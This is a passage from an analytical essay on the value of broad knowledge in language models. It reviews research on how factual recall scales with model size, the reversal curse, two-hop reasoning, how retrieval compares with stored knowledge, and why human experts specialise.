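Multiplying the number of parameters by ten therefore adds about 16 points, and doubling it adds about 5. Scaling keeps adding knowledge, but each gain of the same size takes a larger increase in parameters than the one before.

The slope of this line partly reflects how Li built the test. He sorted the questions into seven equal tiers according to which of six reference models could answer them. Five of these are open models, ranging from 0.5 billion to about a trillion parameters. By design, the smallest can answer the first tier and the largest of the five can answer five tiers, so the score rises by 57 points while size grows about 2,000-fold, or about 17 points for every tenfold increase. Dozens of other models also fall near the line, which the sorting did not guarantee, and size accounts for 91% of the variation in their scores.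 Li cites Kandpal and colleagues (2023), who found a similar logarithmic rise within one family of models.

A model seems more likely to know a fact the more often people write down that particular fact. Among institutions and places with articles in 16 or more language editions of Wikipedia, models got the name right 73% of the time but the founding year only 47% of the time. A famous bridge appears by name in thousands of articles, but few of them mention the year it opened. Models do better on the founding years of academic journals than the journals' fame would suggest, probably because many citations mention the journal with a date.

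Li estimated how scores changed with release date among models of the same size, using 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. The estimated gain was 0.13 points a month, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.04 to 0.33. The interval includes zero, so there was no detectable gain, but it also includes improvements of up to 4 points a year.

This is a preprint by a single author at the start-up Pine AI, and there were good reasons to distrust the first version. Li has said that he and his coding agents produced it in about four days without any review. *Sanity checking incompressible knowledge probes* (Sturb and LawrenceC, 2026) found that the code scored answers differently from what the paper stated, and that about 9% of the questions were ambiguous or had wrong answers. Correcting both problems lowered the test's estimate of the size of GPT-5.5, which OpenAI does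 not disclose, from 9.7 trillion parameters to about 1.5 trillion. Li's revised version gives 4.7 trillion, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion. Such estimates are too rough to be of much use. But the result about time held up in every check that Sturb and LawrenceC tried, including leaving out the open reference models and allowing for differences between companies.

Li's explanation is that facts are incompressible. A founding year that could fall anywhere in about 500 years takes 9 bits to store, and no design improvement will reduce that. This sets the minimum storage a fact needs, but it doesn't show that current networks are full. Newer models might also have failed to improve because their developers didn't train them on obscure facts any more often than before.

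### Reasoning has improved faster than recall

Models of a fixed size have become much better at reasoning. *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) defines a model's *capability density* as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match the model's score, divided by the model's actual parameter count. Across 29 open models, the highest density doubled about every 3.3 months. If that continued for a year, a new model could match last year's with about a twelfth of the parameters.

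The rate is doubtful. Li illustrates the law with a 7-billion-parameter model from 2026 that matches a 70-billion-parameter model from 2023. That is a tenfold gain in three years, but the law implies more than a thousandfold. Sturb and LawrenceC object that the reference models were tiny and that the law counts parameters rather than computing power, so developers could raise density just by training small models for longer.

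There is better evidence that reasoning has improved faster than recall. Li collected the scores developers published for their open models and estimated how much scores on each test rose per month among models of the same size.

| Test | What it mostly tests | Models | Gain at fixed size (points per month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Scientific reasoning | 30 | 1.99 |
| MMLU-Pro, a harder MMLU | Knowledge and reasoning | 25 | 0.82 |
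| MMLU | Knowledge and reasoning | 30 | 0.58 |
| SimpleQA | Recall of obscure facts | 10 | 0.03 |

The SimpleQA figure is based on only ten models, and some of the gain on GPQA Diamond may come from training aimed at questions like those in the test. Even so, the difference between 24 points a year and less than half a point a year is too large to dismiss easily.

The leading commercial models can also grow, so they have improved at both knowledge and reasoning. On Li's test, GPT-5 scored 75.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 82.6%, though the versions between them scored only 68–72%, perhaps partly because they declined to answer more often. The gains in reasoning have been much larger. FrontierMath Tier 4 is the hardest set of mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (QbitAI, 2026) reported that the best score was about 5% in July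 2025 and that GPT-6 Astra reached 97.6% in September 2026. Epoch corrected the set between those dates and reduced it from 50 problems to 43, but this can explain only a small part of the rise.

ARC-AGI-3 puts a model in unfamiliar games without explaining the rules, so knowing many facts helps little. People can solve all of the games. The best model score rose from about 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September on the foundation's standard set-up (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* and *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

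Points on different tests are not equivalent, and a test that starts near zero leaves more room for improvement. But although GPT-4 was broad and poor at reasoning in 2023, that description no longer fits the best models of October 2026 on problems of this kind, partly because developers now let models work longer before answering. The extra time does little for recall. On Li's test it added 2.3 points on average and nothing in the most obscure tier, because a model can't work out a founding year that its weights don't contain.

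### Could a model do without the facts?

If reasoning fits into ever smaller networks and facts do not, perhaps developers should leave most of the facts out. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, has proposed a *cognitive core*, a model of perhaps a few billion parameters that lacks encyclopaedic knowledge but can still reason, use tools and recognise when it needs to look something up. In *Andrej Karpathy — AGI is still a decade away*, an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he argued that current models rely too much on what they have memorised and use much of their size to store low-quality web text.

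Some of the evidence above favours him. The networks of Morris and colleagues began to generalise when they ran out of room to memorise. o3-mini scored high in science but low in history, which suggests that a model can reason well with patchy knowledge. One commenter on the post by Sturb and LawrenceC expected that training models on the very long tail of facts would not be worthwhile, and was surprised that developers hadn't already stopped.

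It is unclear, though, whether facts and reasoning can be separated so cleanly. Li's framework assumes that a model's size is the sum of its parameters for facts, procedures and language, but nobody has yet sorted a large model's weights into these three groups. A toxicologist's skill at diagnosis, for example, consists partly of knowing many poisons. Removing facts may also save less than it seems to, because a mixture-of-experts model already leaves most of its weights unused at any moment. It would help most on a phone, where memory is scarce.

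A small core with a search engine could look up the date of a battle when asked. It would have more trouble with the hospital's press statement. If its weights don't contain the fact that carbon monoxide can leave an oximeter reading normal, the statement's sentence about normal oxygen readings gives it no obvious reason to search.

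## Can a model combine the facts it holds?

A model that has the oximeter fact in its weights may still fail to correct the hospital's press statement. Whether it corrects the statement depends largely on how clearly the administrator's request already connects the two.

There are three levels of integration, and a model can manage one without managing the next. If she asks whether carbon monoxide poisoning can leave a fingertip oximeter reading normal, the model only has to *recall* one fact. If she asks whether she can trust the readings after a fire in foam mattresses, it has to *chain* two facts: burning foam gives off carbon monoxide, and the gas can leave the reading normal. If she only asks it to polish a statement about normal readings, it has to *notice* that the fire bears on the readings, and nothing in her request prompts it to.

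### Recall that works in one direction

In 2023, models could often recall a fact in only one direction. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) on invented facts, such as that the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne, with 30 paraphrases of each. When asked about a description, the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time, but when asked about a name, it gave the right description only 0.1% of the time. They called this failure to get from "A is B" to "B is A" the *reversal curse*.

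GPT-4 had similar trouble with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent, such as Tom Cruise's mother, Mary Lee Pfeiffer, 79% of the time. When Berglund and colleagues gave it the parents it had named and asked for the famous child, it succeeded 33% of the time.

The likely cause is word order. A network that trains on "hydroxocobalamin is an antidote to cyanide" gets practice predicting the poison from the antidote. It gets no practice in the other direction, because it has to predict "hydroxocobalamin" before "cyanide" appears. Other sentences about cyanide will supply that practice, but few people mention Mary Lee Pfeiffer before they mention her son. *Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* (2026) supports this explanation with a controlled experiment, in which models trained on facts in both orders did almost equally well in both directions.

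Most facts are rare, so more data alone won't supply both orders for every fact. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues therefore trained models on each text twice, once forwards and once with the words reversed but the names intact. The models did far better on reversed questions. However, models trained in such ways may still store each fact as two separate entries, one for each direction. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (2026) found signs of this with two related training methods.

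By early 2026, the reversal curse was much weaker in leading models. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it after reading the article up to where the fact appeared. Without the article, they then asked four questions about each fact, two in each direction. GPT-5 without written-out reasoning recalled 82.9% of its stored facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Reasoning cut this gap from 9 points to 2. On multiple-choice questions the reverse direction was no harder, so the models could recognise answers they could not produce.

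GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 had stored 95–98% of the facts, but failed to recall about a quarter to a third of them without reasoning, and 11–12% with it. This gap is partly due to the definitions. A fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as recalled only if it answered all four questions. Obscurity reduced recall more than storage. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of the facts from the least-visited fifth of the pages, but recalled 63.3% of those without reasoning. For the most-visited fifth, the figures were 99.5% and 84.6%.

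### One question, answered two ways

Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, taught models about invented couples and their birthplaces. In one example, Russ is married to Hay, and Hay was born in a city called Showing. The models were asked which city Russ's spouse was born in. Answering takes two *hops*, from Russ to Hay and from Hay to Showing.

Suppose the model has to reply with only the city. A transformer runs the text through its layers once for each token it produces, so it has to make both hops before the first word of its answer. The early layers can get from "Russ" to some internal pattern that stands for Hay. But the network learned Hay's birthplace from sentences that contained the word "Hay", and this question doesn't contain it. The later layers receive a pattern suited to producing the word "Hay", which may not help them look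 up facts about Hay. If it doesn't, the model names a city more or less at random.

If the model is allowed to write out its reasoning, it can first write that Russ is married to Hay, which takes only one hop. "Hay" is then part of the text, so the next run has the name available from the first layer. The model only has to continue "Hay was born in", which closely resembles a sentence from its training. Writing out the reasoning replaces one two-hop question with two one-hop questions, both of which the model can already answer.

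The experiment used 693 such chains. Training included two-hop questions with answers for 450 of them, and the test covered the other 243. All four models, including GPT-4o, recalled the separate facts and did well when they wrote out the steps, but they did no better than chance when they had to answer immediately.

The mismatch between the two forms of "Hay" is a hypothesis, but there is evidence against its main rival, which is that the network stored the second fact in an earlier layer than the first. In that case, it would already have passed the layer holding the birthplace by the time it reached Hay. If facts were spread evenly over the layers, this would spoil about half the questions, leaving accuracy at about 50%. Balesni and colleagues forced one model to store the first fact in an earlier layer than the second, and it still failed.

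The paper's original title, *The Two-Hop Curse*, overstates the problem. In a later experiment, the researchers taught a small open model, Llama 3 8B, only the first fact, such as an invented woman's favourite programming language. The model already had to know the second, such as who created that language. It recalled over 99% of the first facts and about 65% of the second, and immediately answered about 20% of the two-hop questions. If it had always combined the facts it could recall, it would have answered roughly 0.99 × 0.65 ≈ 64%, so it combined them in a little under a third of those cases. The model also had some success when both facts had appeared in the same training document, or when both were in the prompt.

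Researchers have also observed a model combining two facts internally. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) traced how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku gets from Dallas to Texas and then to Austin, the state capital. The model also had a shortcut that went more directly from Dallas to Austin. Shortcuts make it hard to tell whether a model that answers a real-world question correctly has combined facts. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, by Yang, Kassner and colleagues, gives the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model could answer "the United States" simply because the country and the actress often appear together. Yang and colleagues therefore removed questions whose subject and answer might have appeared together in training.

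Newer experiments suggest that a network can combine a fact with others only if its training data included that fact in combination. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026) trained networks on facts about 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The networks correctly answered 97% of questions about single facts, but only about 1% of two-hop questions, which require combining two facts, such as when someone's closest friend was born. Adding combined statements about some of the people to the training data raised two-hop accuracy for those people to as much as 76%. Two-hop accuracy stayed at 1–2% for people who appeared in no combined statement, and three-hop accuracy stayed at 1–2% for everyone.

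*Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar limit in a small network. When the network learned a fact in isolation, its lower layers looked the fact up and its upper layers only turned the result into a word, so the upper layers never learned to look up that fact. Running the text through the same layers twice largely solved the problem, because the second look-up could then use the lower layers, which had learned the fact. Written reasoning has a similar effect.

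These networks were all tiny by current standards, and Karmim and colleagues' largest had 774 million parameters. Balesni and colleagues found that leading models of the time also did worse on real-world questions when they had to answer without writing out the steps, though the gap seemed to narrow in larger models. But it is hard to see how training could cover every useful combination of facts. The 285 subfields of *SuperGPQA* form 40,470 pairs, and each pair contains a huge number of possible links between facts. *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling* adds that a network seems to have to learn each fact only once if it can write out the steps, but twice if it must answer two-hop questions without them, which would use up storage.

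### Facts that no document contains

During training, a model can also infer facts that no training document states. This is a form of *out-of-context reasoning*, so called because the evidence is in the training data, not the prompt. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations For Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) recounts an early example in which a model trained on descriptions of Pangolin, an invented chatbot that speaks German, replied in German when prompted as Pangolin.

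In a harder task, described in *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on distances and directions between known cities and a place labelled only "City 50337". All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the distances included some random error. No training document named the place, but the documents together implied that it was Paris. Afterwards, the model answered questions about the city's country and food correctly much more often than chance, without writing out any reasoning.

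In other tasks, models worked out how biased a coin was from individual tosses, or what a function did from pairs of inputs and outputs. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task both attempted, though the results were unreliable overall and the models never learned some of the functions. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) reports that models also used facts stated earlier in their training to make inferences about examples of behaviour.

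These experiments show that a model can know more than its training text states. They are weaker evidence that it will connect facts from distant fields. The model saw 5,045 examples for each hidden city, all with the same label, and training rewarded it for placing the city correctly on every one. Ordinary training doesn't give a model thousands of chances to learn that a fact from toxicology matters to a press statement.

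### What reasoning training changed

Since late 2024, developers have trained models to write long chains of thought before they answer. A two-hop question is now easy for such a model if it has both facts and is allowed to write out the first step. The failures above therefore mostly occur when a model answers without writing out its reasoning first.

Reasoning also helps models recall single facts, which is more surprising because there is nothing to work out. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Thinking to Recall* with models whose reasoning they could switch on and off. Some of the benefit came from extra computation alone. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 20.6% on the corrected version of SimpleQA with reasoning off, and 26.2% when they replaced its reasoning with a repeated "Let me think." Most of the rest came from related facts that the model wrote down while reasoning.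 When they gave it a short list of those facts and switched reasoning off, it kept most of the gain. However, invented facts in the reasoning made a wrong final answer more likely.

This can be reconciled with Li's finding that extra thinking time added only 2.3 points to recall of obscure facts, if thinking mainly helps a model reach facts it has stored. Calderon and colleagues found that, in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40–65% of the facts that the models had stored but could not recall directly. It recovered only 5–20% of the facts they had not stored. Many of Li's hardest questions probably concern facts that the models had not stored.

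Developers could probably train models to recall more of what they already know. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that four reasoning models did not, by default, reason as well as they could when recalling facts, and that further training with rewards for correct answers improved their recall. Most such training has focused on mathematics and programming.

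### Noticing

A chain of thought lets a model recall one fact after another, but the model still has to identify which fact it needs. If the question is where Russ's spouse was born, identifying the spouse is an obvious first step. Recalling facts about carbon monoxide is a less obvious step when the request is to polish a press statement.

Models seem to rely heavily on a problem's wording to recall the relevant knowledge. *In-Context Examples Suppress Scientific Knowledge Recall in LLMs* (2026) reports that models stopped recalling the formula they needed when a field's vocabulary was removed from scientific problems and the mathematics was left unchanged. *Tracing Knowledge and Reasoning in LLMs* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) cites other recent work in which models had the facts for a task but followed surface cues instead of applying them. This would be a particular weakness for a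 broad model, since distant fields often describe the same problem in different words.

People are not good at noticing connections between facts either. *Emergence is Overrated* (Kilov, 2026) discusses experiments in which people read a military story and then faced a medical problem that called for the same strategy. They rarely used the story unless somebody told them it might be relevant. A model could therefore be poor at noticing connections and still be no worse than most people, and it has many more facts to connect.

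The administrator could ask the model what a toxicologist would object to in the statement. The model would then have to recall or chain facts rather than notice the problem unprompted. But she would have to think of toxicologists, and if she did, she might not need the model's help. She could instead ask it to check the statement from the viewpoint of every relevant specialty, which a broad model can do with little compute. That would catch more mistakes but also raise false alarms that she would have to sort through. Newer models may run such checks without being asked, but the experiments above don't measure how often they do.

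### How much of the breadth is usable

Suppose a task needs a fact that the administrator hasn't mentioned. Let *s* be the probability that the model has stored it, *r* the probability that the model can recall a stored fact when something calls for it, and *n* the probability that the model thinks of looking for it. The chance that the fact gets into the answer is

*s* × *r* × *n*.

This can never exceed *s*, so the facts a model stores set an upper limit, apart from facts it can work out from others. For Wikipedia facts, Calderon and colleagues' results suggest that *s* is about 0.97 and that *r* is about 0.88 when the model uses reasoning. Nobody has a comparable figure for *n*. If it were 0.5, the fact would get into the answer about 43% of the time. Storing every such fact would raise this to 44%, while raising *n* to 0.75 instead would raise it to 64%.

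So for well-documented facts, developers have much more to gain from helping models combine what they know than from adding more facts. In the long tail, *s* is much lower, and a larger model or a search engine can still add a lot. A low *n* would also help explain why models rarely propose unlikely connections in research. Exams hardly test *n*, since their questions usually point to the facts needed. A model's scores can therefore be a good guide to how many specialists' questions it can answer, but not to how often it will bring up one specialist's knowledge while working on another's problem.

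## What does knowledge inside the model add to a search engine?

The hospital administrator had a search engine long before she had a language model. Nearly everything the model told her about cyanide, fire watches and insurance claims is somewhere on the web. This suggests a *deflationary argument* about breadth:

1. What a model knows comes from written text, and nearly all of that text is online.
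2. Anyone with a search engine can find the part they need.
3. Someone who has just found a piece of knowledge can use it as well as someone who already had it.
4. So a model that has memorised the text saves people time, but it doesn't let them do anything new.

The claim about where the knowledge comes from is close to true. A model keeps only a small fraction of its training text, so the web holds far more than any model. Models can infer a few things that no document states, such as a city's identity from its distances to other cities, but these are a small part of what they know. The claims about finding and using the text are much more doubtful.

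### Experts, outsiders and the web

GPQA (Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A), a set of multiple-choice science questions by David Rein and colleagues, has been used to test how well people do with web access but without expertise in the field. According to Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, PhD experts get 65% of the questions right, while skilled people from outside the field get 34% even with web access.

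Each question has four options, so guessing alone would score 25%. If a person works out or finds the answers to a share *k* of the questions and guesses the rest, the expected score is

*k* + (1 − *k*) / 4.

A score of 34% then corresponds to a *k* of 0.12, and 65% to a *k* of 0.53. The outsiders, who could search the web, found about one answer in eight.

Most published model scores are for GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions. Vals AI, a firm that tests models, explains that the expert validators answered these questions correctly and no more than one in three non-experts did. Under that rule, non-experts can't have averaged more than 33.3% on Diamond, so the often-quoted 34% for non-experts must describe a different set of questions, probably the full GPQA. The 65% for experts probably does too. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPQA* page gives an expert score of 69.7%, which can't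 be the validators' score on Diamond, since they got every Diamond question right.

Diamond consists of questions that outsiders missed, so we can't use it to estimate how often a search fails on an ordinary technical question. It does show that many questions have definite answers that capable people fail to find online. The outsiders might also have done better under other conditions. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting such tests, warns that human scores can come out too low when people lack time, tools or strong incentives.

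Models now do better than the experts. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute measured 65.2% for GPT-5.1, 71.7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 92.9% for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-6 Astra has since reached 96.3%, according to Artificial Analysis. Training on similar questions may explain some of the rise, but it can hardly explain a lead of 60 points over people with a search engine.

It is harder to say how much of this lead comes from stored knowledge. From the New World's opinion post *gpqa is not a reasoning benchmark* argues that the test measures highly specific expertise, because it is designed so that generalists fail. Vals AI describes the questions as requiring understanding and reasoning rather than recall. Both are probably partly right, since experts learn their field's methods along with its facts. GPQA therefore counts strongly against the claim that anyone can find and use what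 is online, but it doesn't show that memorised facts alone would close the gap.

### When looking things up helps a model

Researchers can separate what a model remembers from what it looks up more cleanly than they can with a person, because they can switch the model's search tool off. *When Not to Trust Language Models* (Mallen et al., 2022) did this with 14,000 questions about people, places and works, and used Wikipedia page views to measure each subject's popularity. On the 4,000 least popular subjects, GPT-3 got 19% right from memory, and an open model with 6 billion parameters got 15%. GPT-3's extra size helped mostly with popular subjects.

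The researchers then put one paragraph from Wikipedia in front of each question. GPT-3 answered 24% of the questions correctly with or without the paragraph, 17% only with it and 10% only without it. Its accuracy therefore rose from 34% to 41%, but it also missed nearly a third of the questions it had answered correctly without the paragraph. Whether the paragraph helped or hurt depended mostly on its quality, since it contained the answer in 88% of the cases where it helped and 14% of those where it hurt.

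A system that always chose correctly between its memory and the retrieved paragraph would have scored 51%. Mallen and colleagues got part of the way to that score by looking up only the less popular subjects. Their best version, which sometimes had GPT-3 write its own background paragraph instead of retrieving one, scored 46.5%.

GPT-3 is long out of date, but small models still have this problem. *Can Small Language Models Use What They Retrieve?* (2026) tested a model with 7 billion parameters that knew the answers to 18.5% of the questions. Adding retrieved passages raised its score by 8.0 points on the questions it didn't know and lowered it by 51.2 points on those it did. The net effect was

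0.815 × 8.0 − 0.185 × 51.2 ≈ −3.0 points.

Even when the researchers supplied a correct passage every time, the model's score fell 41.6 points on the questions it could already answer. Its overall score still rose, but by only 4.2 points.

Studies usually find that search adds little for the strongest models in fields they have already learned. Radha, Meyerhofer and colleagues (2026) wrote 250 questions for *Assessing Language Models for Scientific Applications* about nuclear fusion in which lasers or other drivers compress a fuel capsule. Gemma 4, a small open model, scored 34.7 without documents and about 49 with either of two retrieval systems. GPT-5.4 scored 63.2 without documents and 63.9 or 64.5 with them, a difference that was not statistically significant.

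This form of retrieval closed about half of the gap between the two models. The remaining gap may reflect weaker reasoning as much as missing knowledge. Reading more did not prevent GPT-5.4's mistakes in physics either. The judges found critical errors in more than half of the leading models' numerical answers.

Searching helps strong models more when a question depends on particular documents. *CORTEX* (2026) tested eight leading models on questions that each require two documents from different domains. On one of its two question types, the best model scored 47.2% from memory, and a single search raised models' scores by 0.3 to 37.6 points. Repeated searching raised Gemini 3 Pro's score by a further 24.9 points but lowered Gemini 3.1 Pro's by 13.2. Access to the right documents seems to help a model much less if it plans its searches badly.

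### Searching with a hunch

What a model already knows also affects how well it searches. BrowseComp is a test of 1,266 questions meant to require sustained browsing. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) found that one model could answer up to 44.5% of them within four attempts without a search tool. When models did have the tool, they often guessed an answer and then used the web to check it. More than half of their queries contained ideas that had first appeared in their own reasoning, not in anything they had retrieved.

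This works badly when the web returns nothing useful. In another experiment, the researchers took a fixed library, removed every document that supported the right answer, and let six models search the rest. The models' average score fell from 26.1% without search to 6.2% with it. When they found nothing useful, the models often abandoned correct answers that they should have kept as their best guess.

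The researchers then wrote 335 new questions that depended on obscure facts from the previous 90 days, which the models could hardly have learned in training. People also tried both sets using only web search, and had to keep going for at least two hours before giving up. The model figures are averages over 11 models.

| | BrowseComp | New questions on recent facts |
|---|---|---|
| People with web search | 30% | 31% |
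| Models with web search | 64% | 36% |
| Best model with web search | 77% | 43% |

The people found the two sets equally hard, but the models' scores dropped by about 29 points on average, which cut their lead over the people from 34 points to 5. So most of the models' advantage on BrowseComp seems to come from what they already knew rather than from being better at searching.

*LiveBrowseComp* rightly treats this as a flaw in older tests of search, because a test of searching shouldn't reward memory. For the administrator, though, a model that can guess the answer and check it is more useful than one that can only search. The comparison with people is rough, because the researchers discarded any new question that any of three annotators could solve within half an hour.

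### Knowing what to look for

A search engine depends on someone to write the query. Suppose the administrator wants the burned mattresses gone before visiting hours. If she searches for how to dispose of fire-damaged mattresses, she will probably find advice about skips and recycling centres. But throwing out the debris could damage the hospital's position with its insurer or in court, so the pages she needs are about *spoliation*, the legal term for destroying evidence. She doesn't know the word and has no reason to suspect that getting rid of the mattresses raises a legal question.

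If she suspected that the law mattered, she could search in plain words for "fire debris legal evidence" and find the relevant law in a few minutes. A model helps her more by mentioning the law when she has asked only about rubbish, although models don't do this reliably.

Models also need background knowledge to write good queries. Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has to understand the context and acronyms in a request before it can search efficiently. *Anticipatory Evaluation of Language Models*, a 2025 study, had models predict benchmark scores. GPT-5 made about three searches per prediction with varied wording, and its error fell from 14.7 to 14.0. Qwen3-32B, a smaller model, made fewer than one search per prediction on average, and its error rose from 19.6 to 20.8. This is only weak evidence that background knowledge helps models search, because the two models differ in many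 other ways.

Knowledge also helps a model judge search results. If two pages disagree about whether a normal oximeter reading rules out smoke poisoning, someone who knows no toxicology can only go by which page looks more respectable. A model can compare both pages with the many accounts of the subject it was trained on, though it can still be wrong where most of those accounts are wrong. Retrieval alone does not settle such disagreements. Radha and colleagues note that the fusion literature is biased towards successful experiments and contains contradictions, so a physicist has to decide whether the retrieved evidence is relevant and consistent.

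Finally, a search usually fetches documents about one thing at a time, while a model can apply many stored facts to the same draft. If a press statement makes 20 claims and specialists in 30 fields might object to any of them, there are 600 combinations to check. At two minutes per search, that would take 20 hours. The model's advantage here is in a sense convenience, as a defender of the deflationary argument could say, but nobody spends 20 hours checking a press statement, so the check won't happen without the model.

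### What search does better

Stored knowledge is nearly useless for recent events. Without a search tool, every model scored below 2% on the new questions in *LiveBrowseComp*. A model's weights also can't contain the valve records in the hospital's basement, though somebody could add them to a document collection that the model searches.

Search is also much more reliable than the model's own knowledge for obscure facts when the question makes clear what to look up. Haas and colleagues found that search tools raised scores on the corrected SimpleQA from at most about 50% to nearly 100%. A larger model could close some of this gap, but it would be an expensive way to store facts that anyone can find in a few seconds.

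Retrieval also gives users documents they can open and cite. Radha and colleagues point out that once training has put information into a model's weights, it is difficult to trace a claim back to the source that influenced it. The insurer will want to see the clause itself, even if the model recalls it correctly.

Developers can also train models to rely on search more. Calibration matters here because a model has to recognise a gap in its knowledge before it can search to fill it. Jackson and colleagues suggest that Claude 4.5 Haiku might suit this sort of work. It answered only 16% of their questions correctly, but its hallucination rate was just 26%. *Search From the Start* (2026) teaches a model to fill gaps by searching during its initial training, and the benefits persist through later training. This is close to the approach Karpathy's cognitive core would need, but it is harder to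 say whether such a model can also learn to search for things that nobody has mentioned.

### People with a model and people with the internet

If a model only saved time, people without one should catch up when they have plenty of time. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of written and computer-based biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Some novices could use the internet but no language models, while others could use several leading models from mid-2025.

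Novices using the internet without models got about 5% right, and those with models got over 17%. The model group was right about 3.4 times as often; the paper's headline figure of 4.16 is an odds ratio. The internet group's scores stayed mostly flat as they worked, while the model group's scores rose on most of the tests. This difference is probably the best evidence that the models provided more than convenience.

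The study had only 57 participants, ten of whom did all the written and multiple-choice tests, and everyone knew which group they were in. The model group could use a research tool that searches the web, so the study compares models with some search to people with search, and doesn't isolate what the models had in their weights.

For one set of tasks, a long virology problem, the researchers gave both groups the key published paper. The internet group scored 58% and the model group 53%, which is not a statistically significant difference. Zhang and colleagues suggest that having the paper turned a problem of finding the literature into one of interpreting it. If so, much of the benefit of models on other tasks comes from leading people to the right knowledge. But some models refused to help with this problem, and part of the instructions was missing, so the result is hard to interpret.

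Novices with models also outscored experts, who had the internet but no models, on three of the four tests that had expert scores. The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, so the comparison favors the novices. More surprisingly, models working alone often beat novices with models. On two of the tests, the models alone scored 49% and 61%, while the novices with models scored 25% and 42%. Someone who doesn't know the field can't easily tell which of a model's answers are good, so some novices probably rejected good ones.

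These were all desk tasks, and practical laboratory work may be quite different. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) tested that kind of work with 153 people.

On more ordinary work, the advantage over a search engine looks much smaller. In *Rethinking Search* (2025), a small study of university students doing academic tasks, students scored 83% using only GPT, 78% using only Google and 90% using both. *Search in Transition* (2026) found a similar pattern with problems from English tests. Students took about 24 minutes with a model, 31 with a search engine and 35 with both, and those who used both were the most accurate. They spent some of the extra time checking one source against the other.

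A better answer also may not improve the user's understanding. In *Exploring The Interaction-Outcome Paradox* (2025), 20 students used ChatGPT and Google to learn how the internet and the power grid work. The paper concluded that richer interactions with a model may not yet lead to better learning. This matters if the administrator wants to handle the next fire without help.

Such comparisons are getting harder to run, because chatbots now search the web and search engines show answers written by language models. Zhang and colleagues had to tell the internet group to switch off Google's AI summaries.

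### What the knowledge is worth for different tasks

The value of a model's stored knowledge depends mostly on how much the user already knows about what to look for. The estimates below compare a person who has only a search engine with the same person who also has a broad model. They are judgements based on the studies above, and they assume that she checks important claims.

| Kind of task | Example | What the model's own knowledge probably adds |
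|---|---|---|
| Recent or local fact | A fire code amended last spring | Almost nothing, and some risk of an outdated answer |
| Obscure fact with an obvious query | The year a small museum opened | Almost nothing |
| Familiar work in the user's own field | Summarising an article, drafting a letter | Some time saved and a few points of accuracy |
| Interpreting a document already in hand | Reading the insurance policy | Uncertain, since help with reading need not depend on stored facts |
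| Technical problem in an unfamiliar field | Whether the patients' oxygen readings can be trusted | A lot, perhaps two or three times as many correct answers on hard problems |
| Problem the user doesn't know she has | The legal risk of throwing out the mattresses | Potentially the most, but nobody has measured it |

The deflationary argument is roughly right about the first three rows, which probably include most of what people type into search engines. It fails for unfamiliar fields, where the internet group in the biology study got about one answer in twenty right despite having ample time. The last row is the hardest to study, because asking someone a question tells them there is something to look for. A fair trial would give people ordinary work containing hidden problems from other fields, then compare how many they found with a search engine alone and with a model.

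## Can one mind with many specialties do better than a team of experts?

The hospital administrator could also call the toxicologist, the fire engineer, the insurance lawyer and the press officer, each of whom is probably better than the model in their own subject. Any advantage the model has over the four of them comes from having all four subjects in one place. How much that is worth depends on how hard it is for people to divide knowledge among themselves and then recombine it.

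### Why people specialise

People start out knowing almost nothing and learn slowly. A retiring engineer can't transfer her training to her successor, who has to start from school. Meanwhile, the amount there is to learn keeps growing. The economist Benjamin Jones calls this the *burden of knowledge*, and in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’* (2008) he points out that people must learn earlier work before they can build on it.

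When there is more to learn in a field, a person can study for longer or specialize more narrowly. In Jones's mathematical model, how much an inventor has to study depends on *b* × *D*, where *b* is the breadth of what she learns and *D* is the depth of existing knowledge. If *D* doubles and she studies only as much as before, *b* has to halve, and she will need colleagues who know the rest.

Jones looked for this pattern in American patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33. Inventors' age at their first patent rose by about 0.66 years per decade, and inventors working alone became about 6% less likely per decade to switch fields between patents. The age figures are the least reliable, because Jones found birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he searched for, and those inventors were not a random sample.

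The comparison between fields was more surprising. Drug patents had 2.91 inventors on average and patents for amusement devices had 1.41, yet inventors in nearly every field got their first patent at about 29. People seem to cope with a deeper field mainly by learning a smaller share of it, and only slightly by studying longer.

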